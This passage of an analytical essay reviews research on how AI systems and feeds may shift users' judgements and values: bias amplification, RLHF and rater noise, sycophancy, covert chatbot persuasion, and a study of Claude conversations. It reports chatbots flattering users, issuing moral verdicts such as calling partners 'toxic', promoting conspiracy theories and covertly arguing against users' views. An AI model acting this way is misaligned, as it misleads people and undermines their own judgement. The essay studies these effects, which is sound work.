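The AI's exaggerated answers and the "AI" label both increased the bias. The label had the larger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. People who thought they were dealing with an AI gave way about a third of the time, even when the answers came from people.

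These results imply that people are highly susceptible to the AI's influence. The classifier's rate was about 15 points above the participants' starting rate, and by the last block they had closed three-quarters of that gap. In the experiments on altered political answers, people had moved only 10 to 14% of the way a week later. But the face experiment measured people while they were still using the AI, and it asked for quick judgements of strangers' faces, about which few people have firm opinions.

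People were less susceptible in another task, where they estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm overstated the percentage by 25 points on average. Over five blocks with it, fifty participants overestimated by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. When participants used both kinds, they said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had equal effects. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a system has influenced them.

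The face experiment ran the loop only once, with different people at each stage. Nobody trained a second AI on the newly biased answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. Without an AI, people tended to lose their early bias towards "more sad" as they practised.

#### Why the AI exaggerated

Glickman and Sharot traced the exaggeration to noise in the training answers. When they gave the classifier accurate labels and switched just enough of them to create a 3-point bias towards "sad", the classifier showed the same 3-point bias. When they gave it random labels with that bias, it classified every array as sad. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so a classifier makes the fewest errors by always giving the slightly more common answer.

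Something similar could happen in RLHF when raters have no real opinion. Suppose they choose a warm reply over a blunt one 53% of the time, almost at random. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(53/47), or about 0.12. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β, the ideal result of training is

chance of a reply ∝ starting chance × exp(score/β)

If both replies start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the odds of a warm reply become exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11 to 1, so the chatbot would be warm 92% of the time. Users would encounter a consistent standard of kindness that hardly any rater held. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how non-attitudes could influence users more than they influenced the raters who gave them.

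#### Faces, jobs and values

The faces and dots tasks have correct answers, so Glickman and Sharot could show that people became less accurate. They were measuring perception, or at least how people report it, and people could come to see a crowd as sadder without changing their view of what matters in life.

Their experiment on social judgement used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. A hundred participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing any generated images, they picked the White man on 32% of trials. They picked him more often after seeing the images, but there was no such increase in a control condition with abstract patterns. This is closer to everyday use of AI, but participants were still judging who probably does a job, and someone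 can believe that most financial managers are White men while thinking it unfair.

### Rewards for outrage

Social media companies train their ranking systems partly on likes and shares. People see the same reactions to their posts, so a like can affect both what the system promotes and what they post next.

William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They found that people expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares than usual. A doubling of likes and shares predicted only a few per cent more outrage the next day. In two experiments with a simulated Twitter, participants also learned to choose outraged posts when those earned more approval.

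The main outcome was what people posted, and people can learn that angry posts do well without becoming angrier themselves. In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues messaged Twitter users soon after they had posted and asked how outraged they felt. Readers saw more outrage in the posts than the writers had reported feeling, so an online community can apparently sound angrier than its members feel.

The pretence could still become real, as it did for some participants in the choice-blindness experiments. To test this, researchers would need to observe the author away from the audience, for example by asking her in private how severely a stranger should be punished.

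Other researchers have changed the ranking system and measured attitudes directly. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This substantially changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. In a ten-day experiment on X published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how prominently hostile political posts appeared. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

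Neither result suggests that feeds quickly change people's values. However, the Meta participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and everyone they followed was still posting for an audience that used them. Removing the algorithm from one person's feed for three months would not undo effects that had already spread through the community.

### Chatbots as moral judges

A feed mostly shows people what others have written, but a chatbot can tell them whether they are in the right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied how often these conversations could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment.

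A transcript rarely shows what a person valued beforehand, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, they looked for users handing moral questions over to Claude. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

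According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 210 had moderate potential. Potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment was more common in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential.

In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asked whether their partner was manipulative or whether they had acted wrongly themselves. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended leaving, without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them.

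A user who accepts such a verdict may not have changed her values. She might always have thought that nobody should put up with manipulation, and only now believe that her boyfriend is manipulative. Sharma and colleagues note that a judgement of someone's character can concern facts as well as values. Her values would more clearly have changed if she used to admire loyalty through a difficult period and now thought it foolish.

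The study found no case in the main sample where someone had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement. But it found apparent cases of distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) and distorted actions (0.018%). Some people had sent messages drafted by Claude and then complained that the words weren't their own.

Sharma and colleagues' count of zero distorted value judgements is weak evidence about reflexive effects, because they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. They acknowledge this limit and compare it to how people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

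#### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions in which users had given a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

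This pattern is worrying for developers who train on approval, but it doesn't show that people liked the conversations *because* Claude took over their judgement. Claude may have been unusually warm or detailed in those conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more reserved answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence of a similar problem. In the experiment, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more. The experiment concerns factual beliefs rather than values, and a later correction reversed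 the effect. Still, it shows that users' approval can reward a system for misleading them.

Whether training passes this on depends on what the reward model has learned. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. From increasingly large batches of these replies, they kept the one the reward model scored highest, which imitates increasingly heavy training. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same as the batches grew.

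So that reward model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it. This counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which users reward dependence and training then produces more of it. But the result comes from one company's model, the prompts were artificial, and the AI that classified the replies was inconsistent. A reward model trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have encouraged the behaviour more.

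In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also appeared within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward more personal subjects doesn't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started giving feedback.

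#### Agreement and apology

Some of the evidence most relevant to kindness concerns sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human feedback can encourage it. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied its effects on people in conflict with someone else. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on AI and mental health, reports their finding that sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, and increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it.

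Together, these findings make a reflexive effect plausible. Raters like agreement, developers train a chatbot to agree, and its users become slower to apologise. But a user may refuse to apologise because the chatbot has convinced her that she did nothing wrong, even though she still believes that people at fault should apologise. Researchers could test whether her standard has changed by asking her later about a quarrel in which she has no stake. If she now thinks that the person clearly at fault needn't apologise either, her standard has probably changed.

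### Whether users are becoming more alike

A change in values spread over millions of users might be too small to see in any one conversation. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in the variety of what people wrote to ChatGPT. They suspected that chatbots learn popular views from people, repeat them with authority, and learn them again from people who now hold them more firmly.

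In the mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, lock-in happens because people count their own opinions twice. Each user gathers some evidence about an unknown quantity and tells the chatbot what she thinks. The chatbot combines everyone's views and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what she said herself. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

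number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1

A trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value. With 100 users, a trust of one-tenth in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any higher trust leads to lock-in. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. The quantity also has a true value, so the group locks in a false belief. Kindness may have no true value, which would leave no basis for calling the result an error.

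They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing people who consulted an authority about controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies' opinions converged near one extreme or the other. The simulation shows how language models behave when researchers tell them to trust an authority, but real people can be much more stubborn.

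#### The evidence from ChatGPT users

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree that grouped specific concepts into broader clusters. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

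Their main measure of diversity takes two concepts at random from what users wrote and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and this cluster has t, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/t) / log(T)

Unrelated concepts meet only at the top of the tree, where t equals T, and have a diversity of 1. In a tree of a million concepts, pairs that always meet in clusters of a thousand have a diversity of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

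Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5, which is weak support for a general decline. The stronger evidence is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards on each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of one of the models. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

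The results were less clear on other measures, particularly for the last GPT-3.5 switch. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the bends didn't just reflect a change in who was using the system. All six of their estimates pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

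Even if the new versions did reduce diversity, the cause may not be a change in users' values. A new version might refuse to discuss certain subjects, so people would stop raising them. It might also be better at some task, such as drafting essays on current affairs, and attract more of that work. Either change would start on the day of the switch. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

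The measure also tracks the topics people write about rather than their values. Two users who ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and a user can switch from asking about religion to asking about taxes without changing any of her views. A fall in diversity could be an early sign that values are converging, but a direct test would have to compare the positions people take.

### How large slow influence could be

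Experiments on deliberate persuasion can help set an upper limit on a chatbot's unintended influence. If a chatbot used to persuade people has little effect on their views, one that merely passes on its raters' preferences probably has less, provided people are exposed to both equally often.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36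 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that unintended political influence is small. Models instructed to argue for one side were clearly persuasive. When models only provided information, their natural political slant had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

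Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that chatbots were more persuasive in debates than professional canvassers and championship debaters. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. A habitually warm chatbot gives no arguments for warmth, so it could influence people's idea of kindness only through familiarity or imitation, which these experiments barely test.

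#### Whether small shifts add up

People may use a chatbot for years, much longer than eight weeks. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, the total after five years would be about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large change. But opinions often drift back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later.

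If 40% of any shift survived each month, about 19% would remain after eight weeks. The total would then level off at about 0.034/(1 − 0.19), or 0.04 standard deviations, however long people kept using the chatbot. The true total could be anywhere between these figures, because whatever survives the first month may last. Over several years, the total depends more on how quickly shifts fade than on the size of each one, but the experiments measure the rate of fading much less well.

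#### Where the limit may not apply

Covert argument may have had a small effect partly because the subject rarely arose. Most people probably don't often discuss one economic policy with a chatbot, but nearly every reply has a tone. A user who has twenty exchanges a day with a warm chatbot would see more than a thousand examples of warmth in eight weeks, so her exposure could be far greater than that of the people in the experiment.

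The chatbot in the experiment also argued against what people already thought, which gave them a reason to resist. A chatbot trained on approval tends to agree with its users, and people may be less likely to resist a standard that flatters them. But a person's idea of kindness draws on a lifetime of experience with friends and family, and is probably harder to change than an opinion on a policy.

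Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good argument about politics, where few people ask for a debate, but it is less reassuring about personal morality, because the users in the Claude study asked outright who was in the wrong. A single open conversation may be a better comparison for those users than eight weeks of hints.

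People can also absorb an opinion while writing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed in 2023 that when people wrote about social media with an opinionated writing assistant, both their text and their answers to a later survey leaned toward the assistant's opinion. The survey answers suggest that people adopted some of that opinion, at least for a short time. The text alone would be weak evidence of this, because a hurried writer may accept whatever sentence appears.

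None of these experiments varied the general manner of a chatbot's replies, which is what a reward model mainly controls. A company could randomly assign new users a warmer or blunter version for a year, then ask both groups to advise a friend without the chatbot. Developers already compare versions to learn which one users prefer, so they would mainly need to add a measure of how the users had changed.
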